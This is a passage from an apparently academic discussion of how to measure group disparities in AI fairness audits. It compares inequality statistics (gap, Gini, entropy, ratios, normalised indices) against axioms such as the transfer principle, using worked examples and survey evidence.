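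The standard deviation does rise, from 7.1 points for model A to 10 for model B. The squared distances from the average of 80 are 100, 0, 0 and 100 for model A, so the standard deviation is the square root of their average, 50. For model B all four are 100, and the square root of that is 10. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.047 to 0.063, the coefficient of variation from 0.088 to 0.125, and the generalised entropy index with α = 2 doubles from 0.0039 to 0.0078.

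The gap stays at 20 points, the impact ratio at 0.78 and the largest absolute deviation at 10 points. A transfer never makes any of them indicate more disparity, so they satisfy the weak principle but fail the strict one.

The mean absolute deviation passes this test, rising from 5 points to 10, but it fails a different one. Suppose model G takes five points from one of B's two lowest groups and gives them to the other, so that its rates are 90, 90, 75 and 65. Those two groups' distances from the average change from 10 and 10 to 5 and 15, which still add up to 20, so the mean absolute deviation is 10 points for both models. Every other measure of dispersion so far rises: the gap from 20 to 25 points, the standard deviation from 10 to 10.6 and the Gini coefficient from 0.063 to 0.070. The mean absolute deviation changes only when a transfer crosses the average, so it too satisfies only the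 weak principle.

The mean absolute deviation has a useful interpretation that explains this weakness. Half of it divided by the average rate is the Pietra index, a standard inequality measure that *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (Mages and Rohner, 2024) defines. The index is the share of the total that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal. For model B it is 0.0625, so one approval in sixteen would have to go to someone in a different group. Moving approvals between two groups that are both below average doesn't reduce that share.

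Tsang and Shehadeh show how closely the gap and the Gini coefficient are related. For both, an auditor can sort the rates from lowest to highest, multiply each by a fixed weight and add up the results. With four groups, the weights for the gap are −1, 0, 0 and 1. For the Gini coefficient they are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the auditor then divides the sum by 16 times the average rate. For model A, the sum for the Gini coefficient is −210 − 80 + 80 + 270 = 60, and the coefficient is 60 ÷ 1,280 = 0.047. Because the gap gives the middle two groups zero weight, changes in their rates don't affect it unless one of them becomes the highest or lowest.

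They also prove that with only two groups, every statistic meeting their conditions, which include translation invariance, is a fixed multiple of the difference between the two rates. With three groups, the mean absolute deviation and the largest absolute deviation rank all models in the same order. These two statistics can disagree only when there are four or more groups, so an auditor who tries out formulas on an audit with fewer groups may wrongly conclude that the choice makes no difference.

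Some statistics fail even the weak principle. In their watermark audit, Nemecek and colleagues counted the languages whose rates fell below 80 per cent of the best-served language's rate. Suppose three groups have rates of 100, 82 and 50 per cent. Moving five points from the middle group to the lowest gives 100, 77 and 55. Those two groups are now closer together and the worst-off group has gained, but the count of groups below the threshold has risen from one to two.

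| Statistic | Anonymity | Zero at equality | Transfer principle | Scale invariance | Translation invariance | Replication | Decomposability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Yes | Yes | Weak | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 − impact ratio | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Largest absolute deviation | Yes | Yes | Weak | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean absolute deviation | Yes | Yes | Weak | No | Yes | Yes | No |
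| Variance | Yes | Yes | Strict | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard deviation | Yes | Yes | Strict | No | Yes | Yes | Only its square |
| Coefficient of variation | Yes | Yes | Strict | Yes | No | Yes | Only its square |
| Gini coefficient | Yes | Yes | Strict | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Generalised entropy | Yes | Yes | Strict | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest group rate | Yes | No | Weak | No | No | Yes | No |
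| Number of groups below 80% of the best | Yes | Partly | Fails | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest distance from a reference group | No | Yes | Fails | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The lowest group rate measures how well a model does, so "weak" in its row means that a transfer to a worse-off group never lowers it. The count is zero when the group rates are equal, but also when they are 100 and 81 per cent.

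The entries under replication assume that the formula divides by the number of groups, K. Lum and colleagues' version of the variance divides by K − 1, and it fails the replication test. Model A's variance is 66.7 by that formula, but it falls to 57.1 if every group appears twice. Tsang and Shehadeh's versions of the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation add up the distances without dividing, so both would rise. These failures are harmless when every model faces the same groups, but they would distort a comparison between an audit of four groups and an audit of eight.

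The variance fails only scale invariance, and the generalised entropy index fails only translation invariance. No smooth statistic can satisfy both conditions, so these two satisfy as many of the axioms as a smooth statistic can. This is a strong argument for them, but only if one accepts all the other axioms, and two of those, anonymity and the strict transfer principle, are open to serious objections.

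### Measuring from a reference group

Many audits compare every group with one reference group, as DiscrimEval did with white men aged 60. An auditor can then report the largest or the average distance from that group. For model A, if the reference group is the one with a rate of 90 per cent, the other groups are 10, 10 and 20 points away, an average of 13.3. If it is one of the groups with a rate of 80 per cent, the distances are 10, 0 and 10, an average of 6.7. Changing the reference group halves the bias score, even though the four rates stay the same.

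Measuring from a reference group can also show a larger disparity after a transfer that helps the worst-off group. Suppose three groups have rates of 90, 70 and 50 per cent and the middle one is the reference, so the largest distance from it is 20 points. If five points move from the reference group to the lowest group, the rates become 90, 65 and 55 per cent, and the largest distance rises to 25 points.

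There is still a good case for giving up anonymity. In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) propose thirteen properties for metrics that compare how high two groups appear in a ranked list, such as a list of job candidates. They assume that one group has suffered discrimination, and their first property is that a metric should show which group the ranking disadvantages. Some of the eleven metrics they examined lack this property. For example, the normalised discounted difference falls below its ideal value whichever group is under-represented near the top, so a reader cannot tell from it whether women or men are ranked too low. A signed difference, which subtracts one group's exposure from the other's, has the property.

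The moral argument against anonymity is that equal shortfalls are not equally harmful. If a hiring model marks down a group that already has trouble finding work, it adds to an existing disadvantage. The same shortfall for a group that employers have long favoured may do less damage, and some people would regard it as a correction. A statistic that satisfies anonymity does not depend on which group has the shortfall, and on this view that is the most important fact about the result.

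Someone who thinks that discrimination by race or sex is equally wrong whoever suffers it will want to keep anonymity. Dropping it is also harder in practice when there are more than two groups. An auditor comparing two groups only needs to say which one has the history of disadvantage, but with the eight groups in Tan and colleagues' Singapore audit, the auditor would have to rank them all or pick one as the standard for the rest. An audit in another country might need a different order. It seems better to compare models by a symmetric statistic and report the signed difference for any group of special concern beside it. This shows the direction of the disparity without letting the choice of reference group change the overall score.

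### Can anyone transfer a group rate?

Pigou and Dalton were thinking about money, which a government can take from one person and give to another. Accuracy cannot be moved from Finnish speakers to Swahili speakers in this way, so for most audits the transfer principle has to be a judgement about two models instead of a description of a transfer. Suppose two models perform differently for only two groups. If the better-off group does a little worse under the second model and the worse-off group does better by the same amount, the second model is less unequal under the principle.

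When a model picks 50 applicants for interview, the transfer is real, because an extra place for one group means one fewer for another. The same is true of positions in a ranking. The transfer principle is most natural in tasks like these, and a statistic that ignores transfers in the middle of the distribution is least convincing, because people gain and lose interviews through those transfers.

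Whether two changes are "by the same amount" also depends on the unit. If one group's approval rate falls from 98 to 93 per cent and another's rises from 60 to 65, the changes are equal and opposite in percentage points, but in log-odds the first group loses 1.31 and the second gains only 0.21. An auditor who works with log-odds would not count this as a transfer. The auditor can apply the principle only after deciding that a step of a given size means the same thing for every group.

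Groups of different sizes raise a further problem. Suppose a model approves 80 per cent of a group of 900 people and 60 per cent of a group of 100. Moving ten percentage points from the large group to the small one makes both rates 70 per cent, and any of the unweighted statistics would then show perfect equality. But the large group loses 90 approvals and the small one gains 10, so the total falls by 80. This is not a transfer in Pigou and Dalton's sense, which requires the total to stay the same.

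The remedy is to state the principle per person. If b approvals move from group 2 to group 1, and the groups have n₂ and n₁ members, the new rates are

y₁ + b/n₁ and y₂ − b/n₂

Moving 18 approvals from the large group to the small one then brings both rates to 78 per cent. Speicher and colleagues build this into their method by assigning each person their group's average benefit and applying the index to the resulting list. In their example of ten people, the first group's average appears twice on the list and the other two groups' averages appear four times each. Under anonymity, individuals are then interchangeable, but groups of different sizes are not. In a matched set, where every group has the same number of copies, the two versions of the principle are identical.

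When group rates are shares of a fixed total, as in *DiSCo*, the measured inequality depends on how the groups are divided. Suppose two cultures each receive 50 per cent of a model's default choices, so the Gini coefficient is zero. If the auditor splits one of them into two groups, with 45 and 5 per cent, the coefficient rises to 0.30 although the model's behaviour has not changed. Yaish and colleagues studied the same problem on digital platforms, where one person can spread their wealth over several accounts. They proved that no measure satisfying the strict transfer principle can avoid it, so an auditor who measures shares should fix the list of groups before looking at any results. Approval rates are less sensitive to the choice of groups, because splitting a group whose members all have the same chance of approval gives two groups with the same rate.

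### Where each index is most sensitive

All statistics that satisfy the strict principle respond to every transfer, but not equally. Suppose a model's group rates are 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, and its developer can make one of two changes. One moves five points from the second-lowest group to the lowest, giving 25, 35, 60 and 80. The other moves five points from the highest group to the second-highest, giving 20, 40, 65 and 75. In both cases the two groups start 20 points apart and end 10 points apart.

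| Index | Fall after the change at the bottom | Fall after the change at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised entropy, α = 0 | 18% | 3% |
| Generalised entropy, α = 1 (Theil) | 12% | 5% |
| Generalised entropy, α = 2 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Generalised entropy, α = 3 | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 5% | 5% |

The parameter α sets where the generalised entropy index is most sensitive. A small transfer δ from group 2 to group 1 lowers the index by approximately

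δ × [(y₂/ȳ)^(α−1) − (y₁/ȳ)^(α−1)] ÷ [Kȳ(α − 1)]

At α = 2 the exponent is 1, so the effect depends only on how many points separate the two groups. The same transfer has more effect between groups with low rates when α is below 2, and between groups with high rates when α is above 2. At α = 1, where a logarithm replaces the formula, the effect depends on the ratio between the two rates. A transfer between groups at 20 and 40 therefore has more effect than the same transfer between groups at 60 and 80, because 40 is twice 20 and 80 is a third more than 60.

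The effect of a small transfer on the Gini coefficient depends on the groups' ranks. The transfer lowers the coefficient by 2δ(r₂ − r₁) ÷ (K²ȳ), where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' ranks from lowest to highest. Both changes in the example are between groups with adjacent ranks, so they have the same effect. In an audit of many languages, most detection rates might be close to 90 per cent, and a dozen groups could rank between two groups with similar rates. A transfer between those two would then lower the Gini coefficient more than an equal transfer between two groups at the bottom that have adjacent ranks but widely separated rates.

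Speicher and colleagues used α = 2, as Nemecek and colleagues did, but this gives no extra weight to the worst-off groups. An auditor who thinks that a disparity between groups with approval rates of 20 and 40 per cent matters more than one between 60 and 80 should use α = 1 or α = 0. When α is zero or less, the index is undefined if any group has a rate of zero, so these values of α are unsuitable for many refusal rates.

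The choice of α often makes little difference. For model A, whose rates run from 70 to 90 per cent, the index rounds to 0.0039 at both α = 0 and α = 2. The choice matters only when the rates are far apart relative to their average, as they tend to be when favourable outcomes are rare.

### What people think when they compare lists

Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell were the first to test the axioms on a large number of people. For *Measurement of Income Inequality* (1992), they gave a questionnaire to 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany who had some training in economics but had not taken a course on measuring inequality. For some questions, the students chose the more unequal of two lists of incomes. Other questions described a change in words. Neither the transfer principle nor decomposability had universal support.

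Support was no stronger for the two invariance axioms. The numerical questions started from incomes of 5, 8 and 10, and either doubled them or added 5 to each. Only 37 per cent of the students answered both questions as scale invariance requires, and 17 per cent as translation invariance requires. Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-Examined*, repeated the questionnaire with 131 students in Poland and found more support for translation invariance (26 per cent) than for scale invariance (16 per cent).

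Later questionnaires focused on transfers. *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2024) compiles five of them, run between 1994 and 2006. Most of the questions started from five people with incomes of 2, 5, 9, 20 and 30. The table gives the percentage of students who agreed that inequality was lower after a transfer. The US column is from *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?* (Amiel, Cowell and Slottje, 2004), which covered 510 students at 17 universities.

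| Transfer | New incomes | 587 students, seven countries | 510 students, US | Range over the five studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | 3, 5, 9, 20, 29 | 74% | 54% | 54–80% |
| Richest to second-poorest | 2, 6, 9, 20, 29 | 61% | 47% | 47–71% |
| Second-richest to second-poorest | 2, 6, 9, 19, 30 | 48% | Not asked | 40–58% |
| Middle to second-poorest | 2, 6, 8, 20, 30 | 40% | 34% | 33–58% |
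| Agreed on every transfer asked about | | 17% | 10% | 10–26% |

The students mostly accepted a transfer from the richest person to the poorest. Support was lower when the transfer involved only one of those two people, and lowest when it involved neither. Only transfers of this last kind leave the gap and the impact ratio unchanged.

Aymeric and Magdalou explain why a reasonable person might reject them. Suppose four people have incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third gives one unit to the second, so that the incomes become 1, 3, 4 and 6. The two people in the middle are now closer together, but the poorest has been left behind by someone who used to be almost as poor, and the richest has given nothing. The step from model B to model A has the same structure. Two groups share the lowest rate of 70 per cent under B, but under A one of them has moved up to 80 and the other is alone at the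 bottom. A is the more equal model by both the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient, but a member of the group left behind might disagree.

In his work on inequality, the philosopher Larry Temkin asks how large a complaint each badly-off person has, and distinguishes several people or levels they might compare themselves with. If groups compare themselves with the best-off group, the complaints are 20, 10 and 10 points under model A and 20 and 20 under model B, so both models total 40. If they compare themselves with the average, the total is 10 under A and 20 under B. If each compares itself with every group above it, the totals are 60 and 80, the same sums used in the Gini coefficient. Whether B is worse than A therefore depends on whom a group may fairly compare itself with.

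Defenders of the transfer principle can reply, with good evidence, that many of the answers reflect confusion rather than a rival view of inequality. In January 2021, Aymeric and Magdalou surveyed 1,028 people chosen to represent the French population. Each compared 40 pairs of income lists that differed by a single transfer, plus four test pairs in which the second list was perfectly equal. On average, respondents got only about 62 per cent of the test questions right. Overall, 38 per cent of answers about the 40 transfer pairs agreed with the strict transfer principle, compared with 52 per cent among the 448 people who got every test question right.

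Jancewicz's interviews support this. Many of the Polish students had answered that inequality stayed "the same" both after doubling every income and after adding the same amount to every income, which makes little sense as a view of inequality. Some said they had meant "I don't know". When Jancewicz asked the students to rank all three lists together, most put the lists at different levels of inequality and so chose one invariance over the other.

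Confusion does not explain everything. Even among the French respondents who passed the test, only 39 per cent of answers accepted transfers that involved neither the richest nor the poorest person, compared with 67 per cent for a transfer from the richest to the poorest. Difficulty comparing lists of numbers would not explain so large a gap. These respondents also cared more about who received the money than about who gave it. Support was 59 per cent for transfers that reached the poorest person without involving the richest, and 52 per cent for transfers that took from the richest without reaching the poorest.

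Much of the disagreement is with the strict form of the transfer principle. For transfers that involved neither extreme, 42 per cent of the answers were that inequality had not changed, and only 18 per cent were that it had risen. Across all transfers, 86 per cent of this group's answers were compatible with the weak principle. The gap, the impact ratio and the mean absolute deviation satisfy the weak principle, so failing the strict one counts against them less than the table of axioms suggests. However, some of those who answered "no change" may have been unsure, as Jancewicz's students were, so the 86 per cent may overstate agreement with the weak principle.

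The French survey also offers some support for the Gini coefficient. Aymeric and Magdalou estimated how much more weight each person's judgements gave to the poorest than to the richest, on a scale where 2 corresponds to the Gini coefficient and higher numbers mean more concern for the poorest. The median was 2.04 or 2.23, depending on the estimation method, but a quarter of respondents were below about 1.4 and a quarter were above 5. When they estimated the weights without assuming a particular curve, between 10 and 36 per cent of respondents had weights consistent with the full transfer principle. About 76 per cent were consistent with a more demanding idea of redistribution, in which everyone below a certain point gains equally and everyone above another point pays equally.

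Amiel and Cowell suggested requiring only that inequality rise when the poorest person gives something to the richest. Every measure of dispersion in the table of axioms meets this condition except the count of groups below 80 per cent, so the condition is too weak to help an auditor choose among them.

A defender can also fairly object that a survey is the wrong kind of evidence, because an axiom is a claim about how people ought to judge inequality, not how they do. But how people actually judge it still matters for an audit, because people read the results. If a company reports that its new model is less biased because the standard deviation has fallen, and the whole drop came from two groups in the middle, many readers would not agree that anything had improved.

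## Choosing between differences and ratios

Scale invariance and translation invariance are rival views of what keeps inequality constant when every group does better. Suppose model C's group rates are 20, 15, 15 and 10 per cent, and a developer raises the average from 15 to 60 per cent. Under scale invariance, inequality stays the same if every rate quadruples, to 80, 60, 60 and 40 per cent, which leaves a gap of 40 points between the highest and lowest rates. Under translation invariance, it stays the same if every rate rises by 45 points, to 65, 60, 60 and 55 per cent, which leaves a gap of 10 points.

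Economists call a statistic relative if it satisfies scale invariance, as the impact ratio and the Gini coefficient do, and absolute if it satisfies translation invariance, as the gap and the standard deviation do. Anyone comparing models A and C has to choose between the two kinds, because C has the smaller gap (10 points against A's 20) but the worse impact ratio (0.50 against 0.78). *Lost in Translation* (2013) takes an intermediate position, placing the change that keeps income inequality constant somewhere between equal gains and proportional gains.

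Kolm called the absolute view "leftist" and the relative view "rightist", because people commonly see an equal rise in everyone's income as more egalitarian than a proportional one. Allanson and Petrie (2012), in *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis*, point out that the labels fit gains better than losses. Suppose an employer makes model A stricter, so that it approves half as many applicants. Halving every group's rate gives 45, 40, 40 and 35 per cent, while subtracting 40 points from each gives 50, 40, 40 and 30, so the worst-treated group does better under the proportional cut. Someone who cares most about that group may therefore want equal gains when approvals rise and proportional cuts when they fall, and neither an absolute nor a relative statistic expresses both preferences.

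### The case for ratios

A ratio compares people's chances, so C's ratio of 0.50 means that a member of the worst-treated group is half as likely to get a favourable output as a member of the best-treated group. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues that differences understate disparities when the outcome is a rare harm. For example, if two groups have error rates of 1 and 2 per cent, one group runs twice the risk of the other, whereas the same one-point gap between 50 and 51 per cent leaves their risks nearly equal.

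*FairLens* found real cases of this kind when it showed models a face and asked whether to invite or promote the person. Qwen3-VL gave an adverse answer for 1.4 per cent of men and 0.3 per cent of women, and Qwen2.5-VL did so for 3.5 per cent of men and 0.8 per cent of women. The differences are only 1.1 and 2.7 percentage points, but both models gave men adverse answers more than four times as often as women.

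Than also objects that a gap can shrink just because errors have become rarer. Suppose an update cuts one group's error rate from 20 to 10 per cent and another's from 10 to 4 per cent. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 6, but the first group's rate is now 2.5 times the second's, up from twice. The gap does not show that the group that was already better off improved proportionally more.

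There are also practical arguments for ratios. A ratio of 1.5 means a 50 per cent higher risk whether the risk is common or rare, so an auditor can compare it across tasks. The best-known legal test, the US four-fifths rule, also uses a ratio. A limit on the difference cannot replace a limit on the ratio, because a difference of one percentage point gives a ratio of 2 when the rates are 1 and 2 per cent, but a ratio of 11 when they are 0.1 and 1.1 per cent.

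Ratios become unreliable when both rates are tiny. InternVL3's ninefold disparity in *FairLens* was between rates of 0.9 per cent for Black people and 0.1 per cent for Asian people. With 171 Asian faces and six questions that had an adverse option, 0.1 per cent is about one answer. A second one would have roughly halved the ratio. Than's remedy is to set a floor, c, for the rate that the auditor divides by:

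ratio with a floor = one group's rate ÷ max(the other group's rate, c)

A floor of 1 per cent on the denominator lowers InternVL3's ratio from 9 to 0.9, but Qwen2.5-VL's only from 4.2 to 3.5. A ratio below 1 means that the numerator is below either the floor or the other group's rate. The floor also needs to be justified, because a high one could hide a serious disparity in a rare outcome.

### The case for differences

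The difference between groups' approval rates measures how many people a disparity affects. If 1,000 members of each group apply, A approves 200 fewer from its worst-treated group than from its best-treated group, and C approves 100 fewer. By this measure, A's disparity affects twice as many people.

Public health researchers have long argued over the same choice between differences and ratios. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of prostate cancer deaths in the United States. Between 1990 and 2005, the death rate fell by 24 per 100,000 among Black men and by 13 among White men, so the difference narrowed from 42.3 to 31.3. But the rate fell by 36 per cent among White men and only 31 per cent among Black men, so the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. Several studies that used only the ratio concluded that inequality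 had increased. Harper and colleagues then imagine a treatment that cuts the two rates to 2.2 and 1.0 per 100,000. The ratio would still be slightly higher than in 1990, although hardly anyone in either group would die of the disease.

Absolute measures sometimes show a disparity growing when relative measures show it shrinking. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8 to 24.1 per cent among American men with less education and from 8.6 to 17.1 per cent among those with more. The difference grew from 5.2 to 7.0 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41. The ratio alone would suggest progress towards equality, even though obesity rose by more percentage points in the group where it was already more common.

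Harper and colleagues conclude that relying on the ratio alone endorses strict egalitarianism, in which equality matters whatever the population's overall health. Asada, in *On the choice of absolute or relative inequality measures*, denies that the choice between differences and ratios is about whether equality matters in itself, and argues that the level of health affects both measures in almost all real comparisons of several populations. Asada seems right that the difference has no special connection with overall welfare, since it stays the same when every group gains by the same amount. The stronger argument for differences is that a percentage point stands for the same number of people at any level.

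### Counting failures instead of successes

A group's success rate lies between 0 and 100 per cent, and subtracting it from 100 gives the failure rate. If a model approves 90 per cent of a group, it rejects 10 per cent. Model A's failure rates are 10, 20, 20 and 30 per cent, and Model C's are 80, 85, 85 and 90 per cent. An auditor could enter either success rates or failure rates into the formulas.

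| Statistic | A, successes | C, successes | A, failures | C, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (points) | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 7.1 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Lowest rate ÷ highest rate | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.047 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.088 | 0.236 | 0.354 | 0.042 |

When the auditor counts rejections instead of approvals, the gap and the standard deviation stay the same, but all three relative statistics reverse the ranking, so that A looks far more unequal than C instead of far less. Both descriptions are accurate. A rejects its worst-treated group three times as often as its best-treated group, whereas C rejects nearly everybody.

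Complementarity is the condition that a statistic should have the same value either way. With the rates written as fractions, it requires

I(y₁, y₂, …) = I(1 − y₁, 1 − y₂, …)

Absolute statistics satisfy it because subtracting every rate from 1 reverses the direction of each difference but not its size. Relative statistics also divide by a rate or an average, and that number changes. For the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation, the effect depends only on the average success rate:

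value for failures = value for successes × ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ)

A's average is 80 per cent, so its Gini coefficient is four times as large for failures as for successes. C's average is 15 per cent, so its coefficient for failures is less than a fifth of its coefficient for successes. Switching from successes to failures can't reverse the ranking of two models with the same average on either statistic, because the switch multiplies both models' values by the same number. The risk of a reversal is greatest when the models' averages are far apart.

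An auditor who requires only that a statistic rank models the same way on success rates as on failure rates is still requiring complementarity, as Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025) prove in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*. Suppose a statistic gives a lower value to one model's success rates than to its failure rates, and a second model's success rates equal the first model's failure rates. The first model then looks more equal than the second on success rates but less equal on failure rates. A statistic can avoid this reversal only if it gives a model's success rates and failure rates the same value.

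The conflict reflects a choice between different views of inequality. If C's success rates double to 40, 30, 30 and 20 per cent, its failure rates drop to 60, 70, 70 and 80 per cent. The best-treated group's failure rate falls by a quarter and the worst-treated group's by only a ninth, so a proportional change in success rates is not a proportional change in failure rates. Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie (2015), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, conclude that there are three views to choose from: absolute, relative to successes and relative to failures.

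Allanson and Petrie call a measure relative to failures "extreme leftist", because it rises even when every group gains the same number of percentage points. If C's average success rate rose from 15 to 60 per cent, the groups would need success rates of about 62, 60, 60 and 58 per cent to keep the ratios between their failure rates constant. The worst-treated group would have to gain about 48 points and the best-treated group about 42.

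Real data can produce large reversals too. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) compared rich and poor households in 43 low- and middle-income countries. In Brazil, poor women were more than 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant. Most births had an attendant, so rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have one. The paper also ranked the countries by the ratio, once for the favourable outcome and once for the unfavourable one. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 for childhood immunisation, 0.32 for child mortality, −0.02 for antenatal care and −0.47 for skilled attendance at birth, where countries that looked more equal by one ratio tended to look less equal by the other.

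Failing complementarity is not always a defect. Allanson and Petrie regard both relative views as ethically defensible in particular contexts, and Houweling and colleagues see value in making researchers choose an outcome explicitly. If a model selects a few people for interview, the success ratio describes how unevenly it distributes a scarce opportunity. If it wrongly turns away a few patients who need urgent care, the failure ratio describes how unevenly it distributes the danger. An auditor with such a reason can defend a relative statistic, but should give the reason before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer could pick whichever ratio makes its model look more equal.

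### Limits set by the overall level

The average also limits how large a disparity can be. Houweling and colleagues work this out for a population that is half rich and half poor. If 90 per cent of all children have had their immunisations, the widest possible split is 100 per cent of rich children and 80 per cent of poor children. The difference can't exceed 20 points, and the ratio of the higher rate to the lower can't exceed 1.25. In general, for two equal groups with an average of m,

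largest difference = 2 × min(m, 1 − m)

largest ratio = 1 ÷ (2m − 1), if m is above one half

The largest possible difference between groups is 100 points when the average is 50 per cent, and it falls to zero when the average is 0 or 100 per cent. The ratio has no upper limit until the average passes 50 per cent. Houweling and colleagues therefore describe a low ratio at a high overall rate as "a necessity, not an accomplishment". In Niger, for example, 303 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five. The ratio between poor and rich was only 1.3, but it could not have been very high with so many deaths overall.

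These limits do not explain the whole pattern. Ratios tended to be lower in countries with 40 per cent coverage than in those with 10 per cent, although neither level imposes a ceiling. A country's overall level also does not determine how unequal it is. In Malawi and Peru, about 55 per cent of births had a skilled attendant, but the difference between rich and poor was 23 percentage points in Malawi and 60 in Peru. Kazakhstan had fairly low child mortality and a ratio of 1.01.

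Houweling and colleagues suggest checking whether the population with the smaller disparity could have had the larger one, given its overall level. Models A and C pass this check. C's four groups average 15 per cent, so they could have had rates of 60, 0, 0 and 0 per cent, and its low average does not force its gap below A's. A's impact ratio could have been as low as 0.20, with rates of 100, 100, 100 and 20 per cent. A model that averages 98 per cent over four groups fails the check because its gap can't exceed 8 points, so it will always have a smaller gap than A or C.

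Researchers often overlook these limits. *When the technical is also normative* (Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei, 2022) reviewed studies that used the concentration index, which measures how health varies with income and is related to the Gini coefficient. The possible range of the standard index narrows as average health rises. Of the 40 studies in which the health measure had both a lower and an upper bound, 20 acknowledged that the range may vary, and only two presented their results relative to it.

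### Statistics that treat successes and failures alike

The simplest solution is to use an absolute statistic, as the economist Guido Erreygers and, separately, Peter Lambert and Buhong Zheng proposed for health data. An auditor who likes the Gini coefficient because it compares every pair of groups can multiply it by the average rate to get an absolute version. The absolute Gini is 3.8 points for A and 1.9 for C, whether the auditor counts approvals or rejections. Absolute statistics have the drawback that Than describes for rare harms.

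Another solution is to combine the two lists. Casilda Lasso de la Vega and Oihana Aristondo proposed indices that use both successes and failures, and *Measuring the Inequality of Bounded Distributions* sets out a framework for analysing them jointly. A simple version averages the two Gini coefficients, which gives 0.117 for A and 0.074 for C. Kristof Bosmans suggested using one index for successes and a different but compatible one for failures.

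Permanyer and colleagues divide a disparity by the largest value it could have at the same average. For rates written as fractions, the standard deviation is largest when every group is at either 0 or 1, and it then equals √(ȳ(1 − ȳ)). The normalised index is therefore

normalised standard deviation = standard deviation ÷ √(ȳ(1 − ȳ))

A has an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.071. The largest possible standard deviation at that average is √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.40, so A's index is 0.071 / 0.40 = 0.18. B has the same average and a standard deviation of 0.10, so its index is 0.25. C's largest possible standard deviation is √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.36, and its index is 0.10. By this index, C is the most equal of the three and B is the least equal.

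Using the coefficient of variation instead of the standard deviation gives the same index, because the average cancels out. The index is the geometric mean of the coefficients of variation for successes and for failures, which for A is √(0.088 × 0.354) = 0.18. Similarly, a normalised Gini coefficient is the sum of the Gini coefficients for successes and for failures, which is 0.23 for A and 0.15 for C. Averaging the two Gini coefficients therefore ranks models in the same order as normalising. In the generalised entropy family, only the version with α = 2 works as a starting point for normalising.

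Normalising also works for scores without a true zero, provided they have fixed limits. For limits L and U, the auditor divides by √((U − ȳ)(ȳ − L)). The ranking of sentiment models E and F by impact ratio depended on where the scale started, but their normalised values are 0.10 and 0.23 for any starting point.

The index rests on a moral assumption that Permanyer and colleagues call the maximality principle, which holds that all lists that are as unequal as possible for their average are equally unequal. A list is as unequal as possible when every group is at 0 or 100 per cent, because no transfer from a worse-off group to a better-off one can then increase the inequality. We already treat all perfectly equal lists as equally equal, whatever their average, and Permanyer and colleagues argue for treating the opposite extreme in the same way. They borrow an analogy from Temkin, in which two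 judges who took bribes in every case they tried could be equally corrupt even if one tried fewer cases.

Not everyone will find the analogy persuasive. Suppose one model serves 99 groups perfectly and fails one completely, and another serves one group perfectly and fails the other 99. Both get the maximum score of 1. Someone troubled that a single group is excluded may think the first model is more unequal, while someone troubled that a single group is privileged may think the second is. Temkin and the economist Gary Fields accept that either concern can be reasonable, but they disagree about which should carry more weight when the average is low and which when it is high.

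The index also doesn't reflect one consistent view of what keeps inequality constant. If C's rates double, the index rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and if every group in C gains 15 points, it falls to 0.08. Its behavior for C is therefore somewhere between the absolute and relative views. But if every group in A gains 10 points, the index rises from 0.18 to 0.24, which is outside that range. Allanson and Petrie found the same shift in an older index by Adam Wagstaff, which also divides by the largest possible inequality, and they class the value judgement behind it as "variable".

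The index magnifies small disparities when the average rate is near 0 or 100 per cent, and it is undefined at exactly 0 or 100. Rates of 100, 100, 100 and 99 per cent give 0.09, almost as high as C's 0.10, although the gap is only one point, whereas the best-treated group under C does twice as well as the worst. The formula also assumes that there could be any number of groups. If four groups average 80 per cent, they can't all be at 0 or 100, and the most unequal list they can produce is 100, 100, 100 and 20. Permanyer and colleagues have another version for a fixed number of groups, which gives about 0.20 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.14 for C. This version keeps the same order but fails the replication test.

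Permanyer and colleagues compared the three kinds of index on health data. Between 1950 and 2015, the average share of children who survived to age five rose from 80 to 97 per cent across 201 countries. Both the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation fell throughout, which suggests steady progress towards equality. The normalised standard deviation hardly changed until about 1990, because inequality was falling only about as fast as its largest possible value, and fell after that. Survival to age one showed the same pattern.

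A researcher who measured relative inequality in child deaths instead of survival would have reached a third conclusion, that inequality was growing in those decades. The normalised index is the geometric mean of the two coefficients of variation, so it could hold steady while the coefficient for survival fell only if the coefficient for mortality rose.

Hepatitis B immunisation, by contrast, started with low coverage, and the average across 152 countries rose from 4 per cent in 1990 to 88 per cent in 2012. The standard deviation rose and then fell, the coefficient of variation fell throughout, and the normalised index was stable at first and then fell. The change in the standard deviation is largely what we would expect from its limits, because coverage can vary most between countries when the average is near 50 per cent. Successive versions of a language model could show the same pattern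 as they learn a new task, with the gap between groups widening and then closing mainly because the average has changed.

### Odds ratios

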